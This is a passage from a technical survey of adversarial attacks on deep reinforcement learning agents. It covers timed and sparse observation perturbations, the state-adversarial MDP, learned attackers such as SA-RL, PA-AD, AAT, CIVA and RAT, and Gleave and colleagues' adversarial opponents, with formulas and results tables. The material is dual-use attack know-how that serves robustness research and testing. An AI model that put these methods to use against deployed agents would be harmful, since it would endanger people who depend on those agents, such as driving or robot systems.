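For a DQN agent, Lin and colleagues use the softmax of the Q-values as the action probabilities. Suppose the lander's most and least probable actions have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 high up, and 0.91 and 0.03 near the ground. Then $c$ is 0.10 for the first 15 steps and 0.88 for the last five, so any $\beta$ between those two numbers selects only the last five steps. At each selected step, they compute a small perturbation that pushes the victim towards its least probable action.

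They varied $\beta$ on A3C and DQN agents in five Atari games. On average, attacking about 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

Perturbing fewer frames without a timing rule makes attacks much less effective. *ARB4WM* tested this on R2-Dreamer, an agent that learns an internal model of its environment from images. The agent's robustness score, where 1 means roughly full performance at every perturbation budget, was 0.58 when the attacks altered every frame, 0.77 when they altered every second frame and 0.94 when they altered every fourth. Attacks on the first half of an episode also did more harm than attacks on the second half (0.75 against 0.81), probably because early errors stay in the agent's memory.

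Lin and colleagues' rule has a weakness, because an agent can strongly prefer one action even when taking another would do little harm. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the rule against an agent driving in the racing simulator TORCS. It tended to pick stretches of straight road, where the agent strongly preferred to hold its course but could easily recover from a swerve. The rule needed about 80 perturbations in a 400-step episode to do as much damage as Sun and colleagues' method did with one perturbation near a corner. For this test, they had to retrain the driver with seven discrete steering positions, because the rule needs a separate probability for each action.

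### Learning when to attack

Lin and colleagues used the threshold because the full problem they had formulated was too hard to solve. In that problem, the attacker chooses a switch $b_t \in \{0, 1\}$ and a perturbation $\delta_t$ for every step to minimise the victim's return, subject to $\sum_t b_t \leq \Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of attacks allowed. Without that limit, even a 20-step descent has about a million possible settings of the switches, and each attack changes the states that follow.

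Sun and colleagues tried two methods. In one, the critical point attack, the attacker trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker uses this network to simulate possible wrong actions and attacks if one of them leads to a sufficiently different outcome. In the racing car task, the attacker compared outcomes by the car's distance from the centre of the road. It tried 200 steering angles, looked three steps ahead, and did best with a threshold of about 0.82. One perturbation was usually enough to make the car crash or lose control. The drawback is that someone has to choose a suitable measure of danger for every task.

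Lin and colleagues had already used a prediction model differently, to lure a victim to a chosen state. Their "enchanting attack" plans a sequence of actions that leads there, perturbs the observation to induce the first action, and then plans again. In three of the five games, it succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target state was up to 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the future hard to predict. The critical point attack avoids much of this difficulty by predicting only a few steps ahead.

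Sun and colleagues' second method, the antagonist attack, trains a second policy to decide when to attack and which action to induce, so it needs no prediction model or measure of danger. This policy observes the state and outputs a number $p$ and a target action. If $p > 0.5$ and the attacker has made fewer than $N$ attacks in the episode, the attacker computes a perturbation that induces the target action. Otherwise the victim sees the true state. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, so choosing when to attack becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Unlike a threshold rule, a learned policy can accept less immediate damage to put the victim in a position where the next attack will do more.

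The antagonist needed three attacks to defeat agents in Pong and Breakout, while Lin and colleagues' rule needed six in Pong and five in Breakout. On four simulated robot tasks, the antagonist needed between one and five attacks.

### "Less is More": timed attacks on driving agents

*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to a car turning left across traffic at a junction without signals. The victim observes its own speed and direction, as well as the six nearest vehicles, and controls only its acceleration. The adversary is a PPO policy that outputs whether to attack and a "lure" action for the victim to take. FGSM or PGD then computes a perturbation intended to produce the lure action.

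It makes three changes to the antagonist attack. The adversary also observes how many attacks it has left and what the victim is about to do. Its reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, because the victim earns reward for speed and an adversary rewarded for the victim's losses might only slow the car down. A training episode ends as soon as the adversary has used its last attack, so the training data excludes steps where it can no longer attack.

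Fan and colleagues trained four victims, using PPO, two other standard algorithms (SAC and TD3), and FNI-RL, a method designed for safe driving. They compared the timed attack with three others. One induces a random action at every step. The second is a PPO-trained adversary that must attack at every step. The third, also PPO-trained, replaces the victim's action directly, which shows what the timed attack could do if every perturbation worked. The table gives the collision rate over 100 episodes with FGSM, followed by the average number of attacks per episode:

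| Victim | No attack | Random, every step | PPO-trained, every step | PPO-trained, timed | PPO-trained, replaces action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% (25.8) | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) | 100% (1.6) |
| SAC | 0% | 47% (24.6) | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) | 100% (3.9) |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% (22.2) | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) | 94% (1.9) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% (23.9) | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) | 94% (2.8) |

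The timed attack caused slightly fewer collisions than the every-step attack but used about a seventh as many perturbations. With PGD against the SAC agent, however, the timed attack had a collision rate of 98%, compared with 79% for the every-step attack. The every-step adversary could have imitated the timed one by choosing the victim's intended action as its lure at unimportant moments, so its lower score there probably reflects incomplete training. The timed attack's collision rates were higher in heavier traffic (88% to 98%) than in lighter traffic (64% to 84%).

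The adversary still made about three attacks per episode when the limit was raised from five to ten. One reason may be that its training episode ended without a reward if it used its last attack before a crash occurred.

Fan and colleagues score each attack on both collisions and how few perturbations it uses, multiplying the collision rate by $e^{-0.05n}$, where $n$ is the average number of perturbations. They report that the timed attack's score was 160% higher than the every-step attack's on average, but the scores in their table give about 120%. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of 0.05. With that value, an attack that causes a collision half the time with 2.5 perturbations scores slightly higher than one that always causes a collision with 17.

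Some of the victims were already weak. The TD3 agent crashed in a fifth of its episodes without any attack, and all four victims had trained for only 12,000 steps. Fan and colleagues call their attack black-box, although FGSM and PGD need gradients from the victim or a substitute. They also do not report the perturbation budget, which makes the results hard to compare with other attacks.

### Changing few features

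An attacker can also alter only a few features of a single observation. The saliency-map attack does this with gradients. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) does it without access to the victim's weights. The attacker submits altered frames to the victim and reads the resulting action probabilities. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates, searches for the positions and values of a few pixels that make some other action more probable than the original action.

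They combined this with a timing rule based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the victim spreads its probability over the $m$ available actions:

$$\zeta(s) = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

$\zeta$ is 1 when all actions are equally likely and 0 when the victim is certain. The attacker attacks when $\zeta$ is below a threshold. In the lander example, if the other two actions have probabilities of 0.25 each high up and 0.03 each near the ground, $\zeta$ falls from 0.99 to 0.29. This rule then picks the same five steps as Lin and colleagues' rule.

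In Breakout, changing one pixel in the selected frames more than halved the scores of agents trained with four algorithms. Attacking an average of six frames, in games that averaged 535 frames, cut the DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. Attacking 27 frames also sharply reduced the PPO agent's score. Attacks in other games needed more pixels, but four were usually enough.

A robot's observation has far fewer inputs than an image, and they differ more in importance. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a white-box attack called STAR that learns which inputs matter in each state. A network outputs a mask $M(s)$ with a 1 for each critical feature and a 0 for each of the others. The perturbation is

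$$\eta = \epsilon\,\left[\beta M(s) + (1-\beta)(1 - M(s))\right]\,\text{sign}(\nabla_s J)$$

Here $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to Lin and colleagues' threshold. With $\beta = 0.75$, for example, critical features move by $0.75\epsilon$ and the others by $0.25\epsilon$. Every feature still changes a little, so STAR is not strictly sparse. STAR trains the mask network with reinforcement learning to lower the victim's return, and adds terms to the network's objective that are meant to push the victim into a wider range of states.

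The victims were PPO agents that controlled two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, using 34 measurements of the body and joints. STAR cut reward by 33.9% on Aliengo and 45.4% on ANYmal, compared with 28.4% and 38.2% for the best of the gradient attacks that treat all features alike. On Aliengo, this advantage was smaller than the typical variation between episodes. STAR concentrated on the body's orientation and the front legs, and its perturbations rose and fell periodically, perhaps in time with the robot's steps. As the formula is written, no feature moves by the full $\epsilon$, so STAR reduced reward more with smaller changes. Its mask network learns from the victim's return, while the other attacks only maximise a loss at the current step.

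### What fewer interventions save

Timing an attack does not necessarily save computation overall. Sun and colleagues trained their antagonists for 8 million frames on the robot tasks, and their prediction models used about 20 million frames of data. FGSM perturbations take so little computation that training on this scale makes little sense as a way to save computation during the attack. It can make sense if each intervention uses up resources or carries risk, or if the attacker will use the policy many times. Not all learned timing needs this much training, since Fan and colleagues' adversaries trained for only 12,000 steps. The threshold rules need no training beyond tuning the threshold, but the attacker still has to read every observation and run the victim's network on it to decide whether to attack.

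Kos and Song saved computation more simply by computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between. The attack still altered every frame, but it worked as well as computing a new perturbation for each one.

Lin, Sun and Fan and their colleagues all argue that rarer attacks are harder to detect, but none of them tested their attacks against a detector. A rarer attack is not necessarily harder to notice, because each perturbation can be large. Sun and colleagues limit the number of attacks but not the size of each perturbation, and Qu and colleagues let a pixel take any value from 0 to 255, far outside the usual perturbation budgets. A single bright dot changes the picture less in total, but a filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours might remove it easily. Finding the dot can also take up to 400 queries to the victim for one frame, though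 starting from the previous frame's solution often shortens the search.

Learned timing does not always beat a trivial schedule either. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who jams the commands sent to a machine, so that it keeps carrying out the last one it received. The attacker blocks commands rather than altering observations, but the timing problem is the same. Against a standard controller that involves no learning, the trained attacker needed 34 time steps of jamming to topple a pendulum in 95% of episodes, and 35 to do the same to a pole on a cart. Jamming continuously from the start took 30 in both cases.

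Timing did help on a simulated quadrotor drone, which can fail by tilting too far or by drifting too far in either of two directions. The trained adversary needed 31 steps of jamming to reach a 95% crash rate, while 80 steps of continuous jamming were not enough. But when reinforcement learning agents flew the quadrotor, jamming in regular bursts crashed two of the three agents with about half as much jamming as the trained adversary used.

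## Adversaries trained to perturb observations

In the antagonist attack of Sun and colleagues, the attacker can intervene only a few times and has to choose the right moments. An attacker who can alter every observation still has to plan which mistake to cause at each step, because the most damaging mistake may look harmless at the time.

### What a single-step attack misses

Suppose a victim is about to take an action worth 10 points in total. Action B would yield 0 points now and 8 later, and action C would yield 1 now and −10 later. An attack that only makes the best action less likely may leave the victim with B, which is worth 8. An attack that minimises the immediate reward also leads to B, because 0 is less than 1. An attacker who plans ahead lets the victim gain 1 point now by steering it to C, for a total of −9.

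An attacker who uses Q-values can still make this error. Q-values include later rewards, but they assume that the victim behaves normally after the current action. Suppose the −10 comes from a trap that the victim enters only if the attacker misleads it a second time, and that the victim otherwise collects 8 points. C then has a Q-value of 9 and B has 8, so an attack that induces the action with the lowest Q-value chooses B. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) calls this assumption "pessimistic" because it underestimates what the attacker can still do.

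They also construct two grid worlds in which simpler attacks cannot achieve the worst outcome. In one, the routes to the goal and to the worst cell both require a step to the right from the same cell. An attack that always pushes the victim away from its preferred action disrupts that step and so keeps the victim away from the worst cell. A timed attack could avoid this problem by leaving that step unperturbed. In the other grid world, timing isn't enough, because the attack can only choose between the victim's normal move and the alternative its loss function selects, and the worst cell lies in another direction.

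### The state-adversarial decision process

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formalised observation attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which adds to an ordinary Markov decision process the set $B(s)$ of false reports the adversary may give in state $s$. The analysis assumes that the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, which is true of most gradient attacks on a frozen network.

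Neither two-player games nor partially observable processes fit this situation. In a two-player game, the opponent's moves change the true state, which both players see correctly. In a partially observable process, observation errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas an adversary chooses errors based on the victim's policy.

For a fixed victim, let $\tilde{V}(s)$ be the expected return from $s$ under the worst adversary. It satisfies

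$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi_v(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

The equation for an ordinary optimal policy has the same form, with a maximum over actions in place of the minimum over reports. The best adversary is therefore an optimal policy in its own decision process, where the actions are reports. Zhang and colleagues prove that the usual solution method works here too. It starts with any guess for $\tilde{V}$ and repeatedly updates it using the right-hand side of the equation. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge on the true $\tilde{V}$. An adversary that picks the minimising report in each state does the most damage possible from every starting state, and it needs neither memory nor randomness.

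In the example above, if there is no discounting and reports can induce any of the three actions, the equation gives $\min(10,\ 0+8,\ 1-10) = -9$. This value accounts for the trap even if the trap requires a second deception, because the $\tilde{V}(s')$ on the right-hand side already includes the effect of further attacks.

This adversary is optimal only against one particular victim, and finding the best victim is much harder. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an adversary has zero return once the adversary mixes up the observations. A random policy's return doesn't change, because it ignores the observations. In some problems, no memoryless policy is best in every state, so the victim has to trade off its return in one state against another.

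### Learning the perturbation directly

A computer can solve the equation for a grid world by going through every state and every report. For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a neural network instead, in an attack later papers call SA-RL. The network takes the true state and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$. The attack adds $\Delta$ to the state and clips the sum to $B(s)$. PPO trains the network on the victim's negated rewards, so the attack does not use the victim's weights or gradients.

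Zhang and colleagues compared SA-RL with Robust Sarsa, previously the strongest attack, on PPO agents that control simulated robots. Robust Sarsa made the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah stop moving, which left them with low scores of 268 and 489. SA-RL made them run backwards, for scores of −872 and −660. For both attacks, these are the lowest scores found in a search over many training settings, so a single training run would usually produce a weaker attack.

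SA-RL does much worse with images. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tested it on Atari games and found that it did hardly more harm than random noise. Against an Atari agent that reads 28,224 numbers, the adversary has to output that many at every step, while the agent chooses among at most 18 actions. Reinforcement learning works by trying random variations and keeping those that get more reward, but small random changes to an image hardly ever change the agent's action. The adversary therefore probably gets nearly the same reward whatever it tries, and has little to learn from.

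### PA-AD: a learned direction and a gradient step

The same paper proposes a way to avoid this problem. A victim that sees the false observation $\hat{s}$ in state $s$ behaves exactly like a victim with a different policy that sees $s$ itself. The attacker can therefore search over changes to the policy, which take only one number per action, and use a gradient method to find the corresponding pixel changes.

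Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD) splits the attack between a director and an actor. The director is a network that takes the true state as input and outputs a direction $d$ in which to push the victim's action probabilities. The entries of $d$ sum to zero because any probability one action gains must come from the others. The actor, which needs no training, uses gradients to search $B(s)$ for the observation that pushes the policy as far as possible in direction $d$. The victim acts on that observation, and the director is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the negative of the victim's reward as its own reward.

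A theorem shows why the actor should always change the victim's policy as much as the budget allows. When an attacker changes the victim's action probabilities in a single state and strengthens that change along a straight line, the victim's expected return only rises, only falls or stays constant. So if a partial change lowers the return, the full change lowers it at least as much. Some worst-case policy therefore lies on the boundary of what the budget allows, and the director only has to learn the direction of the change.

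For a victim that picks actions at random from its probabilities, the exact problem is hard to solve. In practice the actor maximises a looser objective:

$$J(\hat{s}) = \left\lVert \pi_v(\cdot \mid \hat{s}) - \pi_v(\cdot \mid s) \right\rVert + \lambda \cos\left(\pi_v(\cdot \mid \hat{s}) - \pi_v(\cdot \mid s),\ d\right)$$

The first term is larger when the policy changes more. The second is the cosine of the angle between that change and $d$, which is 1 when they point the same way. Suppose a lander fires its main engine with probability 0.7, fires the left thruster with probability 0.2 and does nothing with probability 0.1. The director outputs $d = (-1, 0, 1)$, which moves probability from the main engine to doing nothing. One observation would change the probabilities to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and another to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). With $\lambda = 1$, the value used in the paper, the first scores 0.42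 + 1 = 1.42. The second causes a bigger change, but only partly in the direction of $d$, and scores 0.71 + 0.5 = 1.21. If $\lambda$ were below about 0.57, the actor would choose the second, even though it leaves the probability of doing nothing unchanged.

Other victims don't require this compromise. If the victim always takes its top action, the director picks a target action, and the actor maximises the gap between that action's probability and that of the most likely alternative. This resembles the antagonist attack, except that the adversary doesn't choose when to attack. For a robot with continuous actions, the director picks a target such as a set of joint torques, and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as possible.

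*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that an optimal director and an exact actor together produce the most damaging observation attack possible for any fixed victim and any budget. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a victim that acts on the current observation alone, and an attacker who knows the victim's policy. In the experiments, deep reinforcement learning may not find the best director, and the actor is not exact because it takes a single FGSM step. SA-RL would also be optimal if its training were perfect. The theorem therefore doesn't show which attack does more damage after a realistic amount of training.

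The paper compares them on Atari with equal numbers of training steps. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, each score averages 1,000 episodes, and the middle column gives the lowest score from several gradient attacks that don't plan ahead:

| Victim, game and $\ell_\infty$ budget | No attack | Best unplanned attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing, 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, Pong, 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
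| DQN, RoadRunner, 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Seaquest, 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| A2C, Breakout, 0.0005 | 356 | 74 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C, Pong, 0.0005 | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |

Victims scored lowest under PA-AD in all 13 combinations of victim and game that the paper tested, though planning barely helped the attack in Seaquest. The DQN agent lost every point in Pong under an attack budget of about a twentieth of one grey level. As with the smallest budgets in Huang and colleagues' study, an attacker could only make such a small change inside the agent's software.

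On the simulated robots, the observations are much smaller and SA-RL is a serious rival:

| Victim and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Numbers observed | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 11 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 17 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 17 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 111 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

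PA-AD's advantage over SA-RL was largest on Ant, which has by far the largest observation, but it did worse than SA-RL on HalfCheetah. PA-AD also has more information, since its actor computes gradients through the victim while SA-RL uses only the victim's observed behaviour. PA-AD therefore suits developers testing their own agents or seeking an opponent for adversarial training. The defence PA-ATLA trains agents against PA-AD, as ATLA does with SA-RL.

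### Planning without the victim

PA-AD's director learns by attacking the victim over and over. Qiaoben and colleagues separate the planning from the victim altogether. In the first stage of their attack, the attacker flips the sign of the task's reward and trains a "deceptive policy" that acts in the environment itself and does as badly as possible. In the second stage, the attacker perturbs each observation so that the victim imitates this policy:

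$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_v(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\ \|\ \pi^-(\cdot \mid s)\right)$$

Here $\pi^-$ is the deceptive policy, which sees the true state, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The minimisation uses FGSM or ten steps of PGD. Since the first stage doesn't involve the victim, an attacker could in principle reuse one deceptive policy against every agent that performs the same task. The deceptive policies also needed less training than the victims on Atari, at 1 million steps each compared with 10 to 40 million. For the robots, Qiaoben and colleagues report only 1,000 steps, but they probably mean training iterations, because a single episode can last 1,000 environment steps.

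The drawback is that the plan does not account for the perturbation budget. A deceptive policy may depend on a mistake that no permitted observation can cause, and a partly completed plan may be worse than no plan. In the earlier example, suppose the attacker can induce action C but not the second mistake that leads into the trap. The victim then collects 9 points, more than the 8 it would have earned from B. Training would lead PA-AD's director to switch to B. Qiaoben and colleagues' theorem reflects this problem, since it shows their attack to be stronger than others only if the perturbed victim follows the deceptive policy closely enough in every state.

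With PGD and a large enough budget under the $\ell_2$ norm, the two-stage attack cut a DQN agent's score from 509 to 0 in Space Invaders and from 2,252 to 7 in BeamRider. The best earlier attack in the comparison left 80 and 134 points, respectively. With a single FGSM step, however, the two-stage attack left 308 points in BeamRider, so it did less damage than an FGSM attack through the critic. Imitating a particular policy takes more precision than disrupting the victim's own. But more steps don't always do more damage. Against an A2C agent in Qbert, FGSM left 47 points and PGD left 301. Each Atari score is an average over only five episodes.

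On the robots, the two-stage attack beat SA-RL on Ant (−841 versus −493 in Qiaoben and colleagues' own runs) but lost to it on HalfCheetah (−315 versus −658). They did not test PA-AD, but it scored −2,580 on Ant at the same budget, against what appears to be the same published agent. On Hopper, the two-stage attack scored 112 at a budget of 0.07, slightly better than PA-AD. Its Walker2d score of −30 looks far better than PA-AD's 804, but the two-stage attack had three times the budget.

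### Using past perturbations

SA-RL, PA-AD and the two-stage attack all choose each perturbation based on the current state. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) argues that the attacker should also consider earlier perturbations, so that successive ones form a coherent sequence. Its attack, AAT, is a transformer that reads the recent history of states, actions and perturbations through several attention windows of different lengths. The short windows are meant to pick up information that could change the next action, and the long ones to keep the attack directed at its longer-term goal.

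AAT learns from recordings instead of by trial and error. The attacker first runs the victim, or a substitute in the black-box case, under simple attacks such as random noise or FGSM, and records what happens. The transformer then learns to produce perturbations that make the victim repeat the recorded actions. Most of these recorded attacks will be mediocre, so AAT also estimates each perturbation's advantage $A$, meaning how much better it worked for the attacker than expected. It limits extreme estimates with the formula

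$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.91, while an implausibly high advantage of 100 becomes 9.1. During an attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates, in a single pass, a perturbation to match it. AAT can therefore combine good moments from many poor attacks.

In Breakout, a PPO agent that scored 427 without interference scored 6.9 under white-box AAT, compared with 34.3 under the best rival attack. Against a DQN agent, AAT was about level with TSGE, which also uses a deceptive policy (6.6 against 6.4). AAT's lead was more consistent in the black-box tests, where it left the four victims with 20 to 28 points and the best rival left them with 41 to 48. The paper reports an overall gain of about 3% over earlier attacks that plan for future reward. This matches AAT's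 average white-box lead in Breakout as a share of the unattacked score, while its black-box lead on the same measure is nearly 6%. PA-AD did worse than plain FGSM in the white-box tests. Since PA-AD's actor uses FGSM, this suggests that this version of PA-AD was poorly trained.

The SA-MDP theory casts doubt on the explanation that AAT succeeds because perturbations work better when they are correlated over time. If the victim acts on the current observation alone and the attacker sees the true state, at least one worst-case adversary uses only the current state, so remembering earlier perturbations cannot improve on it. AAT may instead succeed because it is easier to train than its rivals, or because its history supplies information missing from a single Atari frame.

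The argument for correlated perturbations is stronger when the victim has a memory. *CIVA*, also from 2026, attacks DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and acts on a running summary of the images it has seen. The effect of a single perturbed image tends to fade from this summary, but repeated perturbations in the same direction might add up. CIVA uses no reinforcement learning. Before the attack, it runs the victim on clean images and uses PGD to compute 600 perturbations, each consisting of 12,288 numbers, that lower the critic's value estimate. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions along which a set of vectors varies, then reduces them to 32 basic patterns.

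During the attack, CIVA adjusts only the 32 coefficients $\alpha_t$ that say how much of each pattern to add. It blends the best coefficients for the current frame, $\alpha_t^*$, with the previous ones:

$$\alpha_t = 0.75\,\alpha_{t-1} + 0.25\,\alpha_t^*$$

The budget was 24 grey levels out of 255, and the attack began at step 200 of each episode. The table gives average scores over five episodes:

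| Task | No attack | MAD | Fixed pattern | PA-AD | CIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 952 | 935 | 731 | 787 | 704 |
| Pong | 21 | 7 | 18 | 17 | 3 |
| Crafter, a survival game | 10.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

The PA-AD column is for a network that outputs perturbations directly, without a director and actor, so it is closer to SA-RL. The fixed pattern is the method of Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues. Its strong results on the walking robot and Crafter fit the idea that steady perturbations accumulate in memory, but it barely worked in Pong. CIVA's result in Pong is less decisive than the paper's reported 86% drop suggests, because an agent that scores 3 is still winning. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and the drop is 43% of that range.

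*CIVA* also tested which parts of the attack matter on the walking robot. The full attack cut the score by 26%. Replacing the 32 patterns with random ones reduced the damage to 7%, and letting PGD change every pixel freely reduced it to 13%. Removing the blending over time slightly increased the damage, to 27%, so the blending mainly reduces flicker in the perturbation. Unrestricted PGD can do less damage than CIVA, even though it can reach every perturbation that CIVA can, because both minimise the critic's estimate and an image that the critic rates badly doesn't always provoke a bad action. Restricting the search to patterns that recur over many frames may filter out perturbations that fool only the critic. The paper also reports that CIVA takes about a tenth as long per frame as full-pixel PGD. The smaller search space doesn't obviously explain this, because each step still computes a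 gradient for every pixel before reducing it to 32 numbers.

### Steering the victim towards a chosen behaviour

All these attacks aim for a low return, which may not be what an attacker wants. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that collects coins. An attack on its return would keep it away from the coins, but a saboteur might want it to run into a bomb, an outcome that the robot's reward may not cover.

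RAT lets the attacker specify a behaviour by comparing examples. A person looks at two short clips of behaviour and says which is closer to the goal. From many such choices, RAT learns a reward function $\hat{r}$ that predicts the probability of preferring clip 0 to clip 1:

$$P(0 \succ 1) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^0, a_t^0)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^0, a_t^0) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^1, a_t^1)}$$

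If the rewards in the clips add up to 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 73%. RAT uses the learned reward to train an "intention policy" that carries out the desired behaviour itself. At the same time, it trains an adversary to perturb observations so that the victim's actions match the intention policy's. The intention policy has the same role as the deceptive policy in the two-stage attack, but its goal can be anything the attacker can recognise. RAT also learns a weight for each state, so that the adversary concentrates on the states where matching the intention policy does most to produce the behaviour.

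Bai and colleagues tested RAT on simulated robot arms. In one set of tasks, the attacker wanted the arm to move an object to within 5 cm of a wrong location. In the other, it wanted the arm to do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. A program that always gave correct answers stood in for the person. SA-RL and PA-AD received the same number of comparisons, and the "true reward" versions received the exact reward for the attacker's goal. The table gives success rates in percent:

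| Goal and task | PA-AD, true reward | SA-RL, learned reward | SA-RL, true reward | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location, door lock | 4.5 | 39.5 | 76.5 | 87 |
| Wrong location, window | 0 | 23.5 | 99 | 72.5 |
| Wrong location, drawer | 0 | 4 | 57.5 | 76 |
| Wrong location, faucet | 0 | 4.5 | 66.5 | 91 |
| Opposite, door lock | 9.5 | 2 | 8 | 99 |
| Opposite, window | 38.5 | 20 | 63 | 99 |
| Opposite, drawer | 88.5 | 63 | 81 | 92 |
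| Opposite, faucet | 19 | 8 | 7 | 96 |

RAT did best on every task except moving the window to a wrong location, where SA-RL with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. On most tasks, SA-RL did far worse with the learned reward than with the true one, so much of its trouble came from the quality of the reward. Unlike SA-RL, RAT trains its adversary with gradients that pass through the victim. This can't fully explain RAT's lead, because PA-AD also uses the victim's gradients and failed on most of the tasks. Bai and colleagues attribute the low success rates of SA-RL and PA-AD to the gap between the states that the victim visits under attack and those that the desired behaviour would lead to.

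The intention policy matters most. Without it, success fell to between 0 and 22% on four tasks where the full attack had achieved 81 to 99%. The learned weights had a smaller and less consistent effect. Removing them lowered success by 8 to 11 percentage points on two drawer tasks, made almost no difference on one faucet task, and raised success by 5 points on the other.

Bai and colleagues also attacked Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded data rather than by trial and error. The attack made a simulated cheetah run backwards and do a push-up, and a walker balance on one foot. They present these results as image sequences without success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attack produces these behaviors.

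## Opponents trained with PPO to beat a fixed agent

The observation attacks described so far require altering the victim's inputs. A rival player or another driver can rarely do that, but can still choose how to behave where the victim can see them. In 2019, Gleave and colleagues tested how much damage such behavior can do by using PPO to train opponents against simulated robots whose policies were fixed. In these two-player games, some opponents learned to make a capable robot fall over by lying on the ground in front of it. This was the original PPO baseline attack.

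### The games and the victims

The victims were trained policies that Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had released for several games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each player controls a robot's joints. It observes the position, velocity and contact forces of those joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The robots are humanoid except in Sumo Ants, where they have four legs.

| Game | Victim's task | How the adversary wins | Number of victims |
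|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Run past a blocker to a finish line | The runner never gets there | 1 |
| Kick and Defend | Score a penalty against a goalie | The ball stays out and the goalie stays near the goal | 3 |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing longer than the other wrestler | The victim falls first | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | The same | The victim falls first | 4 |

In the original sumo games, the game was a tie if a player fell before being touched. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a win for the player left standing, so an adversary could win without contact.

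Bansal and colleagues had trained the victims by self-play, in which each agent practises against older versions of its opponent, for 680 to 1,360 million environment steps. Self-play should make an agent hard to exploit, because an opponent that finds a weakness also gives the agent a chance to fix it. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the ideal result is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because no opponent can exploit a player that uses its equilibrium policy. In a cooperative task such as driving, even the best policy may have to trust other people to behave sensibly, so a successful attack would not show that the training had failed.

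In the two asymmetric games, the adversary always played the blocker or the goalie. Gleave explained in an interview with Filan (2020) that a goalie wins by default if the kicker malfunctions, while an adversarial kicker would have to make the goalie fail and then still score. Early experiments with both roles favoured the goalie. The team did not revisit the comparison after improving its method, so the results cover only the roles that can win by disruption alone.

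### Training the adversary

The adversary had only black-box access to the victim. It started from random weights and received a reward only at the end of each game. Bansal and colleagues had used a similar reward for the victims but added more frequent rewards early in training to help them learn basic skills. Gleave told Filan that the approach had seemed bound to fail against such a good victim, and that it worked because a co-author, Michael Dennis, kept trying.

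Gleave and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rate and three other PPO settings by a random search over 100 combinations, using the games Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans. In the final version, eight copies of the game ran for 2,048 steps each before every update, and PPO made four passes over the resulting 16,384 steps. They stopped training after 20 million environment steps, or about 1,220 iterations, because more training brought little improvement. One run took about eight hours on four processor cores.

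Training one adversary took 20 million steps, between 1.5% and 2.9% of what the victims had received, hence the often-quoted figure of "less than 3%". Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim from different random starting points, and their win-rate tables show the best of the five. Training all five took 100 million steps, which is still only 7% to 15% of the victim's training, not counting the search for good settings.

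Jiang, Tian and colleagues (*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) and Wu and colleagues report that methods that give the adversary more guidance outperform this baseline.

### Where the adversary won

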